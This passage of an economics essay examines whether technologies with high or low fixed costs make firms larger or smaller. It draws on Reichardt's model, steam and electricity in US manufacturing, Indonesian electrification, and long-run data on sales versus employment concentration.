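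Malone and colleagues expected rivals and regulators to correct this kind of bias. United Airlines' first reservation system let travel agents book only United flights. American Airlines competed with a system that listed every airline's flights but put its own at the top, and United copied it. Other airlines and the Civil Aeronautics Board, then the industry's regulator, eventually forced both to drop the biased listings. But the market for reservation systems stayed in few hands, and United and American kept charging other airlines a significant fee.

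Defenders can argue that a small firm that depends on a platform is still a small firm, because it makes its own investments and can fail on its own. This argument supports the prediction about the number of firms, but it means giving up the claim that sales or profits will be spread more widely.

### Headcount, outsourcing and entry

If this view is right, companies will employ fewer people for a given amount of sales. AI that replaces staff would have the same effect, so headcount alone is not enough to distinguish the two explanations. It can help to look at a firm's purchases from other firms as a share of its sales. Outsourcing raises this share by replacing wages with suppliers' bills, while automation raises it only by the cost of the software.

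Outsourcing should grow fastest for tasks that are easy to describe and that many customers need. The internet has since provided a much larger test of this than airline reservations did. The effect of outsourcing on firm size depends on who takes on the work. Suppose ten firms employ 100 people each, and each outsources the work of 30 of them. If a hundred three-person firms take it on, average employment per firm falls from 100 to about 9, and the largest employer's share of all jobs falls from 10% to 7%. If one contractor hires all 300 people instead, it becomes the largest employer, with 30% of the jobs, even though each original firm has shrunk.

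A firm that outsources may still grow. A retailer that no longer runs its own lorries or payroll, for example, could use the management time it saves to open more shops. Coase allowed for this by separating integration, in which a firm takes over its suppliers' or customers' work, from combination, in which it takes over transactions that other firms were organising. Lower costs of using markets directly discourage only integration, so the largest firms' share of sales could rise even as they outsource more.

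The clearest prediction is that more companies will start, and that they will start smaller, because a new company that can buy bookkeeping, design and legal work in small amounts needs fewer employees and less money to open. Imas and colleagues already describe start-ups as leaner. They attribute this to AI that is good at tasks but still poor at coordinating, so on their account it may not last.

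## The view that the effect depends on a technology's fixed costs

Reichardt (2025), in *Scale-Biased Technical Change and Inequality*, argues that a technology's fixed cost determines whether it favours large or small firms. This differs from the scale-bias and coordination views, which each hold that new technologies push firm size mostly one way. Equipment that is expensive to install but cheap to run favours large firms, while equipment that is cheap to install favours small ones. Two technologies that do the same job can therefore have opposite effects, and Reichardt tests the theory on one such pair, steam engines and purchased electricity.

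### Choosing a job, then a technology

As in Lucas's model, people choose between working for a wage and running a firm. Those who choose to run a firm give up the wage before they learn how productive they will be. Once they find out, they either close at once and earn nothing, or pick a technology and start producing. Each firm makes one product, slightly different from every other firm's. In equilibrium, the expected profit from starting a firm equals the wage.

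Two numbers describe a technology. The first, a, sets the marginal cost: an owner with productivity z needs a/z units of labour for each unit of output. The second, k, is the fixed cost. Nobody would use a technology that was worse on both counts, so among those in use a lower a always comes with a higher k. An owner's profit is

profit = B × (z/a)^(s−1) − k

where s is the elasticity of substitution (how readily buyers switch between products) and B stands for demand and wages. B rises when total demand grows and falls when wages rise.

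Larger firms gain more from a lower marginal cost because of the exponent. If s is 3 and an owner halves a, the price also halves, because owners set prices at a constant markup (here 1.5). Buyers then want eight times as many units, so revenue and profit before the fixed cost both quadruple. An owner who was making 100 before the fixed cost gains 300, and one who was making 4 gains 12, but both would pay the same k for the new equipment.

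### An expensive machine and a cheap device

Let s = 3 and B = 1, so that profit is (z/a)² − k. At first the only technology has a = 1 and k = 4. An owner breaks even when z² = 4, so only firms with productivity z above 2 operate.

Now someone invents a machine with a = 0.5 and k = 64. An owner with a productivity of 4 would break even with it, but earns 12 with the old technology. The machine is more profitable only when 4z² − 64 exceeds z² − 4, which requires a productivity above about 4.47.

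The firms that install the machine cut their prices and hire more people. This takes customers from other firms and raises wages, so B falls. If it falls to 0.8, owners who still use the old technology need a productivity of 2.24 to break even. An owner at 2.1, who used to make 0.41, would now lose 0.47, and so closes. An owner at 3 stays open but makes 3.2 instead of 5, while one at 10, who installs the machine, goes from 96 to 256. The fall in B also means that fewer owners buy the machine, because it now pays only for those with a productivity above 5.

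Suppose instead that the invention were a cheap device with a = 1.25 and k = 1, so that it needs a quarter more labour per unit than the old technology but has a quarter of the fixed cost. If B stayed at 1, firms with a productivity of at least 1.25 could enter, and those up to 2.89 would use the device. Firms between 2 and 2.89 would switch to it from the old technology despite its higher marginal cost, because they sell too little to justify the old technology's fixed cost of 4. B would fall in this case too, because the new firms compete for customers and workers.

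How far B falls depends on how many highly productive people there are. A fall to 0.8 after the machine arrives fits a Pareto distribution of productivity with an exponent of about 3.55. Reichardt's equations then give the other figures in the table. The last three rows are relative to a starting level of 100.

| | Old technology only | Machine added | Cheap device added |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
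| Firms operate above a productivity of | 2 | 2.24 | 1.35 |
| Productivity of owners using the new technology | – | Above 5 | 1.35 to 3.12 |
| Number of firms | 100 | 67 | 404 |
| Average employment per firm | 100 | 149 | 25 |
| Wage | 100 | 125 | 117 |

Both inventions raise wages, but one cuts the number of firms by a third and the other quadruples it. The number quadruples in large part because the Pareto distribution puts many people just below the old threshold, so the direction of this change is more informative than its size.

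### The highest and the lowest fixed cost

Reichardt calls a technology large-scale-biased if it raises the productivity (z/a) of every firm above some cut-off and of none below it, and small-scale-biased if it does so for every firm below some cut-off and for none above it. Reichardt's central result is that a new technology is large-scale-biased if and only if it has the highest fixed cost of all the technologies in use, and small-scale-biased if and only if it has the lowest.

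A new technology's fixed cost can also fall between those of the old technology and the machine. Suppose firms already use both, and an invention with a = 0.7 and k = 20 appears. With B at 1, owners between 3.92 and 4.74 would adopt it. The largest firms would keep the machine and become no more productive. But wages would still rise, so the smallest firms would close and the average firm would grow. The same happens with any invention that the smallest firms don't adopt. If old and new technologies coexist, the average firm shrinks only when the invention makes it cheaper to start a firm.

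These results depend partly on Reichardt's assumption that productivity follows a Pareto distribution, which has no upper limit. However high the fixed cost, some firms are productive enough to pay it, so the technology with the lowest marginal cost is always adopted by someone. In a real industry with a few dozen firms, a machine could be too expensive for all of them.

The elasticity s must also exceed 2. Demand and wages rise together in the model. Higher demand raises B and higher wages lower it, and the effect of wages is stronger only if s is above 2. Below that, the adopters' growth would raise other firms' profits. Reichardt cites an estimate of about 6 for US manufacturing, and notes that an s of 2 or less would mean prices were at least double marginal cost and workers received half of output or less. Neither fits the data, so this assumption seems fairly secure.

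The assumption that old technologies stay in use is much less secure. If the machine's fixed cost were 6 instead of 64, every owner would prefer it and the old technology would disappear. Reichardt treats such cases separately because the simple rule no longer holds. When one technology completely replaces another, the entry threshold moves with a × k, which here drops from 4 to 3. The average firm ends up 31% smaller, even though the fixed cost has risen by half.

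A high fixed cost therefore helps large firms most as long as it keeps other firms from adopting the technology. This fits the prediction in Firooz, Leduc and Liu's *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?* (2026) that concentration first rises and then falls as AI spreads.

### Profits relative to wages

The theory also links firm size to inequality between owners and workers. The chance of success multiplied by the average profit of successful owners has to equal the wage, because otherwise more or fewer people would try to run a firm. In the example, 22% of people try whichever technologies exist. When the machine cuts the number of firms by about a third, their chance of success falls by the same proportion, so average profit has to rise by 49% relative to the wage, as average employment does. With the cheap device, average employment and average profit relative to the wage both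 fall by three quarters.

Reichardt's data on US manufacturing between 1890 and 1920 show this link, but it is weaker than the theory implies. Where the average firm was 1% larger, the ratio of profits to wages was about 0.63% higher, rather than 1%. The model also makes the crude assumption that people who fail earn nothing, whereas in Poschke's account owners who close their firms become employees.

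All workers in the model earn the same wage, so it leaves out wage inequality. Eeckhout, Kircher and Lafuente (2024), in *Technological Change in Quantities*, study wage inequality with German data that match workers to employers. In their model, technologies that let firms expand increase the differences in firm size. These technologies moderate wage inequality within blue-collar and white-collar occupations but widen it between the two groups.

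### Branches, mergers and managers

Each firm in Reichardt's theory is a single plant. This is reasonable for a steam engine, which serves one building, but not for software that serves many branches. *The Adoption of Non-Rival Inputs and Firm Scope* (Jiang and Rubinton, 2024) presents a model in which firms also choose how many sites to run. Each extra site spreads the cost of the software further, but it adds management costs and takes some customers from the firm's other sites. In the paper's US data, firms with more sites are more likely to invest in custom software, but among the firms that do, those with more sites devote a smaller share of their investment to it.

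Jiang and Rubinton estimate that cheaper custom software explains about 20% of the rise in the sales share of the largest 1% of firms between the late 1980s and 2018. When they assume that every firm already uses such software, a fall in its price reduces concentration. So the one-plant assumption leaves out an important way for firms to grow, but their results support Reichardt's emphasis on which firms adopt.

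The theory also leaves out mergers. If B is 1, two owners with a productivity of 4 each earn 12 with the old technology and would earn nothing with the machine. If they merged, kept both products and shared one machine, they would earn 64 + 64 − 64 = 64 together, compared with 24 before. Mergers would let mid-sized firms use expensive technology, and the number of firms would fall by more than the model predicts.

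Coordination costs are a more serious omission, because they can produce scale bias without any fixed cost. Suppose a firm's coordination cost per unit is 0.01 times the number of units it makes. A firm making 10 units pays 0.10 per unit, and one making 100 pays 1.00. A technology that halves this cost saves the small firm 0.05 per unit and the large one 0.50. Lashkari and colleagues describe information technology in roughly this way. Firms in Reichardt's model also do all their own work, so a technology that makes outside suppliers cheaper to use cannot shrink them. A technology with a low fixed cost could therefore still favour large firms if it mainly made them easier to manage, and one with a high fixed cost could lead firms to outsource.

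### Productivity, size and staff

In the model, the most productive owners run the largest firms, but *Scalable versus Productive Technologies* estimates that productivity rises with revenue only up to about the 90th percentile of firms and then declines sharply among the largest. Returns to scale keep rising among the largest firms, which means that their output grows by more for a given increase in all inputs. The paper attributes roughly two thirds of the variation in firm size within industries to differences in technology. These findings count against the assumption that size follows the owner's talent, but not against the broader claim, because technology is still the main reason some firms are so much larger than others.

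Labour is the only input in the model that varies with output, and payroll is a fixed share of sales. Firms that install the machine with a fixed cost of 64 employ more people because their sales rise by more than wages. The owner with a productivity of 10 has 3.2 times the sales and, with wages up by a quarter, employs about 2.6 times as many people, although each unit takes half the labour. If the machine's fixed cost were only 6, every firm would adopt it and wages would more than double. Wages would then rise by more than sales at each existing firm, so each would employ about 15% fewer people. *Automation, Firm Size and Skill Groups* finds that investment in automation in Portugal created jobs in small firms but led to job losses in larger ones. A technology can raise large firms' productivity while cutting their workforces, so a test that uses only employment could miss its scale bias.

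Most modern technologies also change several costs at once, as Reichardt acknowledges. Steam and purchased electricity are useful for a test because they did similar work in factories and differed mainly in cost structure. Even so, the economists Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz found that electric motors increased the demand for skilled workers. To separate this effect from that of cost structure, Reichardt compares factories that bought electricity with those that generated their own, since both used the same motors. There is no such clean comparison for computers, which require up-front spending on software, make managers' work easier and make it cheaper to deal with suppliers.

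Reichardt names two further simplifications. The model takes inventions as given, but in an economy dominated by large firms, inventors may have more reason to design equipment for those firms. It also assumes that owners can always finance the fixed cost. If they had to rely on their own savings, an expensive technology would also exclude productive people who were not already rich.

### Who pays the fixed cost

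These gaps make it hard to use the theory to forecast the size of an effect. It is more useful for predicting the direction, which requires knowing whether each user pays the fixed cost or a supplier pays it and charges by use.

Suppose a supplier buys the machine with a = 0.5 and k = 64 and rents out its capacity by the unit. Including the rental charge, a customer's marginal-cost parameter is 0.8, and the customer's own fixed cost stays at 4. Every firm that used the old technology now rents. Owners with a productivity above about 6 still buy their own machine. With the same Pareto curve as before, the average firm, not counting the supplier, is 12% smaller than before the invention. If renting had been impossible, the average firm would have been 49% larger than before the invention.

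A technology's scale bias can change when somebody starts selling its output, even though the machine is the same. Factories that could buy electricity no longer needed a steam engine to generate it. But a supplier who has paid the fixed cost of 64 needs enough customers to earn it back, so the cost may limit the number of suppliers even after it stops limiting the number of users.

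## Steam and electricity: did factories grow or shrink?

A factory with its own steam engine had large annual costs however much it produced, while a factory that bought electricity from a power station paid almost entirely for what it used. If fixed costs determine whether a technology favours large or small producers, steam should have made factories larger and purchased electricity should have made them smaller. Reichardt tested this on American census data from 1850 to 1947 and found both effects. Other studies seem to contradict the finding on electricity, largely because they count different factories.

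### What power cost a factory

In 1874 a 50-horsepower steam engine and its boiler cost $5,331, more than 13 times what an unskilled factory worker earned in a year. The average American engine in 1889 was about that size. Over a 30-year life, replacing it cost only about $80 a year. But the engine also needed an engineer at $618 a year, a fireman at $433, oil and repairs. This brought the annual cost before fuel to $1,378, or between three and four unskilled workers' wages. About three quarters of this fixed cost was the pay of the engineer and fireman, whom the factory needed however little it produced.

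A 50-horsepower electric motor cost £81 in Britain in 1925. Replacing it cost £2.46 a year, about 2% of an unskilled worker's wages, while the electricity to run it at full load cost nearly £800. Reichardt estimates that fixed costs, measured in wages, were nearly 200 times higher for a steam engine than for an electric motor. The ratio calculated from the underlying figures is closer to 150, and those figures compare American engines with British motors from half a century later. They also leave out interest on the purchase price. Including interest at 5% for both machines would reduce the ratio to about 65, which is still large.

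The next table uses Reichardt's estimates of the total yearly cost per horsepower, including fuel or current, for a machine running at full load ten hours a day.

| Capacity in horsepower | Steam engine (US, 1874) | Motor on purchased current (UK, 1925) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | $176 | £19 |
| 10 | $109 | £19 |
| 50 | $52 | £18 |
| 100 | $36 | £17 |

A 10-horsepower steam engine cost three times as much per horsepower as a 100-horsepower one, whereas a small electric motor cost only about a tenth more per horsepower than a large one. Staff and equipment explain much of the difference for steam, but the 10-horsepower engine also burned more than twice as much coal per horsepower. Steam engines also took up a lot of space and had to run at full capacity even when the factory needed only a little power.

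The cost of power may have been large enough to affect the size of factories, because it was much higher relative to payroll in small ones. If each worker needed one horsepower, a workshop with five unskilled workers and a 5-horsepower engine would have paid $652 a year before fuel, a third as much as its whole payroll. A factory with 500 workers and a 500-horsepower engine would have paid $3,641, less than 2% of its payroll. Damron (2025), in *Gains from factory electrification*, cites an estimate that energy made up only 0.5% to 3% of total production costs, but that average presumably reflects large factories more than small ones.

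### Shafts, belts and wires

In a steam-powered factory, the engine turned long shafts, and leather belts carried the motion from the shafts to the machines. Managers had to put the machines where the belts could reach them, and could not easily run a few machines without the rest. With electric unit drive, each machine had its own motor, so managers could arrange machines in the order of the work and shut down one part of the factory for repairs. Damron cites an estimate that moving materials accounted for more than 20% of the average factory's wage bill, so a better layout could save far more than cheaper power.

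A factory could have all these advantages without buying any electricity. Many installed electric motors but generated the current themselves, usually with a steam engine, and so still needed a boiler, an engineer and a fireman. The share of American factories' non-electric power capacity that was used to generate electricity for their own use rose from about 15% in 1909 to 66% in 1939. Reichardt counts such plants as steam-powered because they still had the fixed costs of steam power, despite their electric motors.

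In 1880, large plants were much more likely than small ones to have a steam engine. By 1929, electric motors were about equally common in plants of all sizes. Most small plants bought all their electricity, while large plants were more likely to generate their own. According to an earlier version of Reichardt's paper, the average steam engine around 1910 had a capacity of 93.4 horsepower and the average electric motor 8.5.

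The date of electrification depends on whether we count current that factories generated themselves. Counting it, Damron reports that electricity's share of the power used in American manufacturing rose from under 10% in 1900 to almost 80% by 1930. Purchased electricity became the dominant source of power only around the 1930s.

### Coal states and hydropower states

Large plants used steam, but steam did not necessarily make them large, since an owner who expected to employ 200 people had more reason to buy an engine than one who expected to employ five. Atack, Bateman and Margo's *Steam Power, Establishment Size, and Labor Productivity Growth in Nineteenth Century American Manufacturing* (2008) uses samples of individual factories from the censuses up to 1880. As Damron summarises it, factories with steam produced more per worker, but most of the benefit came from larger size and a finer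 division of labour, and little from any basic difference between steam and water power. This links steam closely to size but does not show which caused the other.

Reichardt therefore uses instrumental variables, which are outside factors that change who adopts a technology but affect the outcome only through adoption. For steam, the factor is a state's access to coal. Reichardt estimated how much coal lay in the ground before anyone mined it, and gave more weight to deposits that were cheap to ship to a given county in 1830, before the railways. Later decisions about where to mine or build railways therefore cannot influence the measure. For electricity, the factor is a state's hydropower potential, the power its rivers could supply whether or not anyone had built a dam. Coal was cheaper in states with good access to it, and electricity was cheaper in states with more hydropower potential.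 The two measures are almost uncorrelated, which makes it possible to separate the effects of steam and electricity.

Reichardt measures the average number of workers per establishment in each industry and state. The data come from the printed tables of the US Census of Manufactures for every decade from 1850 to 1940 and for 1947, which Reichardt digitised into 51,263 entries covering an average of 386 industries per census. Reichardt compares the same industry in different states in the same year, adjusting for population density and access to customers. From 1850 onwards, plants in states with good access to coal grew relative to plants elsewhere. Plants in states with high hydropower potential followed the same trend as others until electric motors arrived in the 1890s, and then became smaller relative to plants elsewhere.

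Reichardt estimated that a 1% increase in steam horsepower per worker raised average plant size by about 1.1% between 1860 and 1890, while a 1% increase in purchased electricity per worker lowered it by about 0.4% between 1900 and 1939. The steam estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2 to 1.9. The electricity estimate is tighter, at roughly −0.6 to −0.2. The two are not strictly comparable, since steam is measured by engine capacity and electricity by the amount purchased.

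Reichardt also finds that in 1890, better access to coal led factories to use more steam and less water power, but had almost no effect on how much power they used per worker. The steam estimate of 1.1 therefore mostly measures the effect of using steam engines instead of waterwheels, and waterwheels also require a large upfront investment. This makes it a less direct test of the fixed-cost theory than a comparison between steam and hand work would be. The electricity estimate is closer to what the theory requires.

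Coal-rich states might have had larger plants for some other reason, such as better banks. To check, Reichardt looked at the quarter of industries that used the least power in 1890. If banks were the cause, plants in these industries should have grown too, but access to coal had no effect on their size. Hydropower potential likewise had no effect in the quarter of industries where purchased electricity was the smallest part of the fuel bill. These checks work well for causes that affect all industries alike, but less well for the use of coal in furnaces, because an industry that needs a lot of heat, such as iron, often needs a lot of power as well.

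City data from 1880 onwards show the same two patterns and help distinguish the effect of electricity from that of waterwheels. A state with many good rivers had both cheap electricity and good sites for waterwheels, so either could explain why its plants shrank. But a waterwheel has to stand beside the river, while power lines could bring current from elsewhere in the state. (Even in 1932, only 5.7% of it crossed state borders.) Reichardt therefore separated the hydropower potential within 50 miles of each city from the potential in the rest of its state. Most of the effect came from the more distant rivers, which could not have turned the city's waterwheels.

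As Reichardt's theory predicts, profits followed the same pattern as plant size, rising relative to wages with steam (an elasticity of about 1.1) and falling with purchased electricity (about −0.5). Dutch tax records suggest that the profits from steam went to factory owners. Between 1880 and 1920, the richest 1% gained a larger share of wealth in municipalities that relied more on steam. Inequality rose sharply in the textile city of Enschede, but not when Reichardt excluded the 22 main factory-owning families.

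### What happened to the plants that electrified

Industry averages don't show how individual factories changed, and the original census forms from these decades no longer exist. Damron instead used reports that North Carolina's Department of Labor and Printing published between 1905 and 1926, which list individual factories' workforce, output and power sources. Damron linked the reports to follow 714 cotton mills over time, and also collected 15,738 records of factories in other industries. From 1905 to 1926, the share of cotton mills using electricity rose from 5% to 83%, while the share using steam fell from 82% to 17%.

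Factories that electrified may have been better run to begin with, so Damron compared each cotton mill with itself before and after electrification, and with mills that had not electrified. The mills that electrified increased their output and productivity relative to the others. Damron also found that manufacturers who electrified had not moved to better products or started running night shifts, which rules out two other explanations for these gains. The reports give total wage bills only for factories outside textiles. Among those, the factories that electrified paid higher average wages, but labour's share of output fell.

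The growth of the electrified plants is compatible with Reichardt's finding about averages, though it seems to point the other way. It does raise a question about costs, because corporations were more likely to electrify than partnerships or individual owners, which Damron attributes to their easier access to capital. If electrification cost as little up front as the price of a motor implies, access to capital should hardly have mattered. But an existing mill probably had to buy many motors, wire the building and move its machines, while a new mill could plan for electricity from the start. Electricity may therefore have had a low fixed cost for new plants and a considerable one for established plants, and Reichardt's figures cover only the new ones.

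*Powering Up Productivity* (Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues, 2020) studies the same period across the United States. Its data cover 142 industries in 134 urban areas between 1890 and 1940, or between a third and half of American manufacturing. Electricity was cheap near hydroelectric plants, which most benefited industries that already used a lot of power. The paper therefore measures the gap between power-intensive industries and others in counties within 70 km of a large hydroelectric plant, and compares it with the same gap in counties further away. This comparison removes effects shared by a whole county or a whole industry.

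Output per worker rose quickly. Being near a hydroelectric plant raised productivity by about 4% by 1900 and 11% by 1920 in an industry at the 75th percentile of power use in 1890, relative to one at the 25th. The effect on jobs depended on how large the factories had been in 1890. On the same comparison, the estimates imply that by 1900 employment had fallen by roughly 9% where the average factory was already large and risen by roughly a third where it was small. This contrast is absent in 1910, returns in 1920 and 1930, and is no longer statistically reliable by 1940.

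Fiszbein and colleagues' explanation is that large firms faced less competition. When electricity cut costs, large firms needed fewer workers per unit, but they kept more of the saving as profit and did not make many more units. Small firms in competitive industries cut prices and sold more. This is plausible, but Fiszbein and colleagues had no data on prices, so they used average plant size as a proxy for market power, and a large plant does not always have market power.

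The number of plants also tended to fall in industries with large plants and rise in those with small plants, although the estimates are statistically significant only in some years. Across all industries, the number of plants showed no clear change. The implied change in workers per plant is the growth in employment minus the growth in the number of plants. In the estimates without controls for 1890 levels, this change is positive for both groups in every census year except 1930, but the margins of error are wide enough that the true change could be zero. These results give no sign that cheap electricity made plants smaller, as Reichardt found it did.

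I would not put much weight on either result alone. Fiszbein and colleagues cover only large urban counties, so their data would not include a new workshop in a small town with a power line. Because they compare industries within a county, they would also miss any fall in plant size shared by industries that use a lot of power and those that don't. Reichardt's state tables include the small towns but rely on differences among fewer than fifty states.

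### Indonesia in the 1990s

*Does Electrification Cause Industrial Development* (Kassem, 2018) uses records of individual firms to study a more recent case, the Indonesian island of Java between 1990 and 2000. During that period, the state electricity company increased the number of transmission substations from 115 to 279, and the share of the island with electricity rose from about 40% to more than 90%. Manufacturers had often run their own generators before the grid reached them, so many made the same switch that Reichardt studied, from generating power to buying it.

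The government may have extended the grid first to places where industry was already growing. To get around this, Kassem worked out the cheapest grid that would connect the separate power systems Dutch colonial utilities had left behind. A place's distance from this hypothetical grid affected when it got electricity, but should have had little to do with its industrial prospects in 1990.

Places that got electricity gained manufacturing firms, workers and output, and Kassem concludes that this was new activity, not simply firms moving from elsewhere. More firms opened each year, but more also closed. The average firm grew, producing more and using more inputs. Kassem argues that electricity made it cheaper to start a firm, which increased competition and drove out the least productive firms.

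Cheaper entry makes the average firm smaller in Reichardt's model, because less productive owners can survive, but larger in Kassem's account, because they can't. Both effects could happen at once, and which is stronger may vary from place to place. But the Indonesian census covers only firms with at least 20 workers, so it leaves out the smallest firms, which cheap power should help most.

### How adopters can grow while the average falls

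A made-up example shows how these studies could all be right. A town has ten plants with 50 workers each when a power line arrives. Four plants electrify and grow to 70 workers each, four carry on as before, and two close. Twelve new plants open, two with 30 workers each and ten with 8 each.

| Measure | Before the power line | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average workers, plants that electrified | 50 | 70 |
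| Average workers, all plants | 50 | 31 |
| Average workers, plants with at least 20 | 50 | 54 |
| Share of workers in the four largest plants | 40% | 45% |

Following existing plants, as Damron did, would show that those that electrified grew by 40% while the others stayed the same size. Dividing total employment by the number of establishments, as Reichardt did, would show that the average plant shrank by more than a third. A census of plants with at least 20 workers, like Kassem's, would show two entries, two exits and a rise in average size.

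The evidence is mixed on whether American industry gained the many small newcomers that this example requires. Fiszbein and colleagues found more plants in industries where plants were already small, but not overall. The North Carolina reports include many tiny businesses outside textiles, but Damron could not reliably follow them from year to year because they often changed the names they reported under. One manufacturer appears as "Jug Town" in 1915 and under its owner's name in 1918. Without the original census forms, it is hard to tell whether the average fell because small plants opened or because existing ones cut staff.

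Fiszbein and colleagues found that where plants were already large, productivity rose with little growth in jobs. A plant could therefore produce much more with the same number of workers, and Reichardt's employment measure would record no growth. Average employment could even fall while output per plant held steady or rose.

### Large plants and large companies

In the example, the four largest plants increase their share of workers while the average plant shrinks. State averages would hide this increase. There is some reason to suspect that it happened, since Fiszbein and colleagues found fewer plants in the industries where plants were already large. Reichardt's theory predicts the opposite, that cheap purchased power should take business away from the largest producers. A direct test would require the sizes of individual plants before and after electrification, across many states.

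The American studies also count establishments, although Reichardt calls them firms. This probably makes little difference to the mechanism for steam, since the owner of two mills needed two engines. It matters more for electricity, because a company could close one large steam-powered mill, open several smaller electric ones and employ more people in total. Plants in the hydropower states became relatively smaller in decades when large companies' share of American sales was growing, and a census of establishments cannot show how many of those smaller plants large companies owned.

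## A century of company size: sales became concentrated, employment did not

American tax returns cover whole companies, including what the factory censuses miss. Kwon and colleagues used them to measure the largest corporations from 1918 to 2018. The top 1% held 70% of all corporate assets in the early 1930s and 97% in 2018. The share held by the top 0.1% rose from 47% to 88%.

Sales became similarly concentrated in other rich countries, but employment mostly did not. The rise in sales concentration is hard to attribute to electricity or computers, because large companies gained market share in decades when neither technology was spreading fast.

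### Reading company size from tax tables

Individual companies' tax returns are confidential, but each year the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax agency, publishes tables that group corporations by size and give the number in each group and their combined finances. The tables group corporations by profit from 1918 to 1974, by assets starting in 1931, and by sales starting in 1959.

Suppose 10,000 corporations own assets of 1,000. The top band has 60 corporations that own 500, and the second has 80 that own 80. The top 1% is 100 corporations, so it includes all of the top band and half of the second. Adding half of the second band's assets to the 500 gives 540, or 54% of the total. The true share is a little higher, because the 40 largest firms in the second band own more than half of its assets. Kwon and colleagues mainly fit a Pareto curve to each band and let its steepness vary between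 bands. They also tried lognormal curves and the simple calculation above, and the three sets of results have a correlation of over 0.99.

Concentration rose even between groups with similar numbers of companies. The number of corporations grew from 463,000 in 1930 to 5.8 million in 2010, so the top 1% grew from about 4,600 companies to 58,000, which could have inflated its share of assets. But the top 0.1% in 2010 was about 5,800 companies, not many more than the top 1% in 1930. By 2018 the top 0.1% held 88% of assets, compared with 70% for the top 1% in 1930. Kwon and colleagues found similar trends when they tracked fixed numbers of firms, such as the 500 largest manufacturers.

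Between 1934 and 1941, tax rules required most corporate groups to file a separate return for each subsidiary, which made large groups look smaller than they were. Kwon and colleagues find rising concentration under each set of filing rules, so changes in the rules are unlikely to explain the trend.

Sales are less concentrated than assets, but they also became more concentrated. The top 1% of corporations had 60% of corporate sales in 1959 and 80% in 2018. Most of the gains went to the top 0.1%, and they came from the share of mid-sized corporations, since the bottom half already had almost no sales.

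The rise came at different times in different industries. The table gives the top 1%'s average share of corporate assets in each decade.

| Sector | 1930s | 1950s | 1970s | 1990s | 2010s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All corporations | 72% | 74% | 85% | 93% | 97% |
| Manufacturing | 67% | 70% | 85% | 91% | 95% |
| Mining | 54% | 59% | 78% | 89% | 93% |
| Services | 46% | 46% | 57% | 80% | 87% |
| Retail and wholesale trade | 49% | 44% | 54% | 74% | 86% |

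Concentration rose most in manufacturing and mining before the 1970s, and in services and trade afterwards. In older records, the 100 largest manufacturers held about 20% of manufacturing assets in 1909 and over 50% by the 1970s.

### The same trend in ten other countries

For *Business Concentration around the World*, Ma, Zhang and Zimmermann (2026) collected similar official tables for Germany, Austria, France, Switzerland, Denmark, the United Kingdom, Australia, Canada, Singapore and South Korea. In the countries with sales figures, the top 1% of firms typically had about 50% of all sales in the 1950s and about 80% by the 2010s. Profits and equity capital (the money shareholders have put in) also became more concentrated.

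By contrast, the 1% of firms with the most employees had roughly half of all jobs throughout the twentieth century. *Long-Run Evolution of the Size Distribution of Businesses* (2026), a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), charts the concentration of both sales and employment for four countries. The figures below are approximate readings from its charts.

| Country | Top 1%'s share of sales | Top 1%'s share of employment |
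|---|---|---|
| United States | 60% in the 1960s, 80% in 2020 | Between 50% and 60% from 1980 to 2020 |
| Germany | 50% in the 1930s, 73% in 2020 | About 50% for most of the period |
| France | 60% in the 1950s, 75% in 2000 | 65% around 1970, 55% in 2020 |
| Switzerland | 50% in the 1960s, 87% in 2020 | 40% in the 1930s, 47% in 2020 |

"Stable" therefore summarizes employment shares that drifted in different directions. The American line starts only around 1980, because the census figures on firms by number of employees begin in 1978. Kwon and colleagues put the top 1%'s share of US jobs at 55% in 1979 and around 60% in the 2010s. Nobody has a comparable American series for the decades when factories electrified.

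The sales figures are not perfectly comparable either. An earlier draft of the study, Ma, Zhang and Zimmermann (2024), explains that the Swiss tables include sales by Swiss companies' foreign operations, while the German and Austrian ones count only domestic sales and exports. Swiss firms' recorded sales grew from about 2.5 times GDP in 1995 to 5.5 times in 2020, so some of Switzerland's 87% probably reflects expansion in other countries. The German and Austrian figures may understate how dominant the largest firms there have become.

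### Why sales and jobs diverged

If the top 1% of firms by sales were also the top 1% by employment, with half of sales and half of jobs, they would sell as much per worker as the other 99%. With 80% of sales and half of jobs, they would sell four times as much per worker. This is only a rough guide because the two rankings don't contain exactly the same firms. A commodity trader with a few hundred staff can be in the top 1% by sales but far below it by employment.

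Ma and colleagues attribute this pattern to automation. Machinery and software have become cheaper over time, and large firms are more willing to pay the fixed cost of automating. Suppose an industry has sales of 1,000 and 1,000 workers, and one firm has a tenth of each. It installs machines that halve the labour needed per unit and doubles its sales to 200, taking the extra sales from its rivals. It still employs 100 people, while its rivals now need only 800 instead of 900. Its share of sales has risen from 10% to 20%, but its share of jobs only to 11%.

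Now suppose the firm is a retail chain that cannot automate much. To double its sales, it must double its number of shops, so it employs 200 people and its share of jobs rises to 20%. Ma and colleagues use this difference to explain why the largest firms' share of employment rose almost as much as their share of sales in retail and wholesale trade, but stayed stable in other sectors.

As evidence, they point out that capital per worker has risen much more in American manufacturing than in American trade since the 1940s. This is consistent with their explanation, but it compares whole sectors and does not show that large manufacturers automated more than small ones. Firooz, Liu and Wang (2023) come closer to testing the mechanism. They use an instrumental variable to isolate the effect of automation on US industries, and conclude that it helped the largest firms grow relative to the rest.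 In their model, firms pay a fixed cost to use robots, so larger firms are more likely to use them, and sales become more concentrated than employment. But these are modern robots, and the gap between sales concentration and employment concentration is much older.

Two other explanations for the gap are higher markups, which raise sales without adding staff, and outsourcing, which removes staff without reducing sales. Neither fully explains the evidence, according to a summary of the 2026 study from the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago, but each may have played some part.

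National employment concentration stayed stable even though jobs also moved between industries. According to Chicago Booth Review's *What the Growth of Big Business Means for Jobs*, about a tenth of all US jobs shifted from manufacturing to services between 1992 and 2017, and employment is less concentrated in services. That shift would have lowered national concentration while the growth of retail chains raised it. The shift cannot fully explain the stability, because Ma and colleagues also find little long-run change in employment concentration within manufacturing.

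This evidence fits poorly with the idea that technology enlarges firms by making people easier to supervise. In the simplified version of Lucas's model, the largest firms' share of employment should rise with their share of sales. That happened in retail and wholesale trade, but not in manufacturing.

### One company, many plants

Smaller electrified plants are consistent with this record because a company can grow by adding plants. According to Cao, Hyatt and colleagues, average firm size rose between 1990 and 2014 mainly because companies did this.

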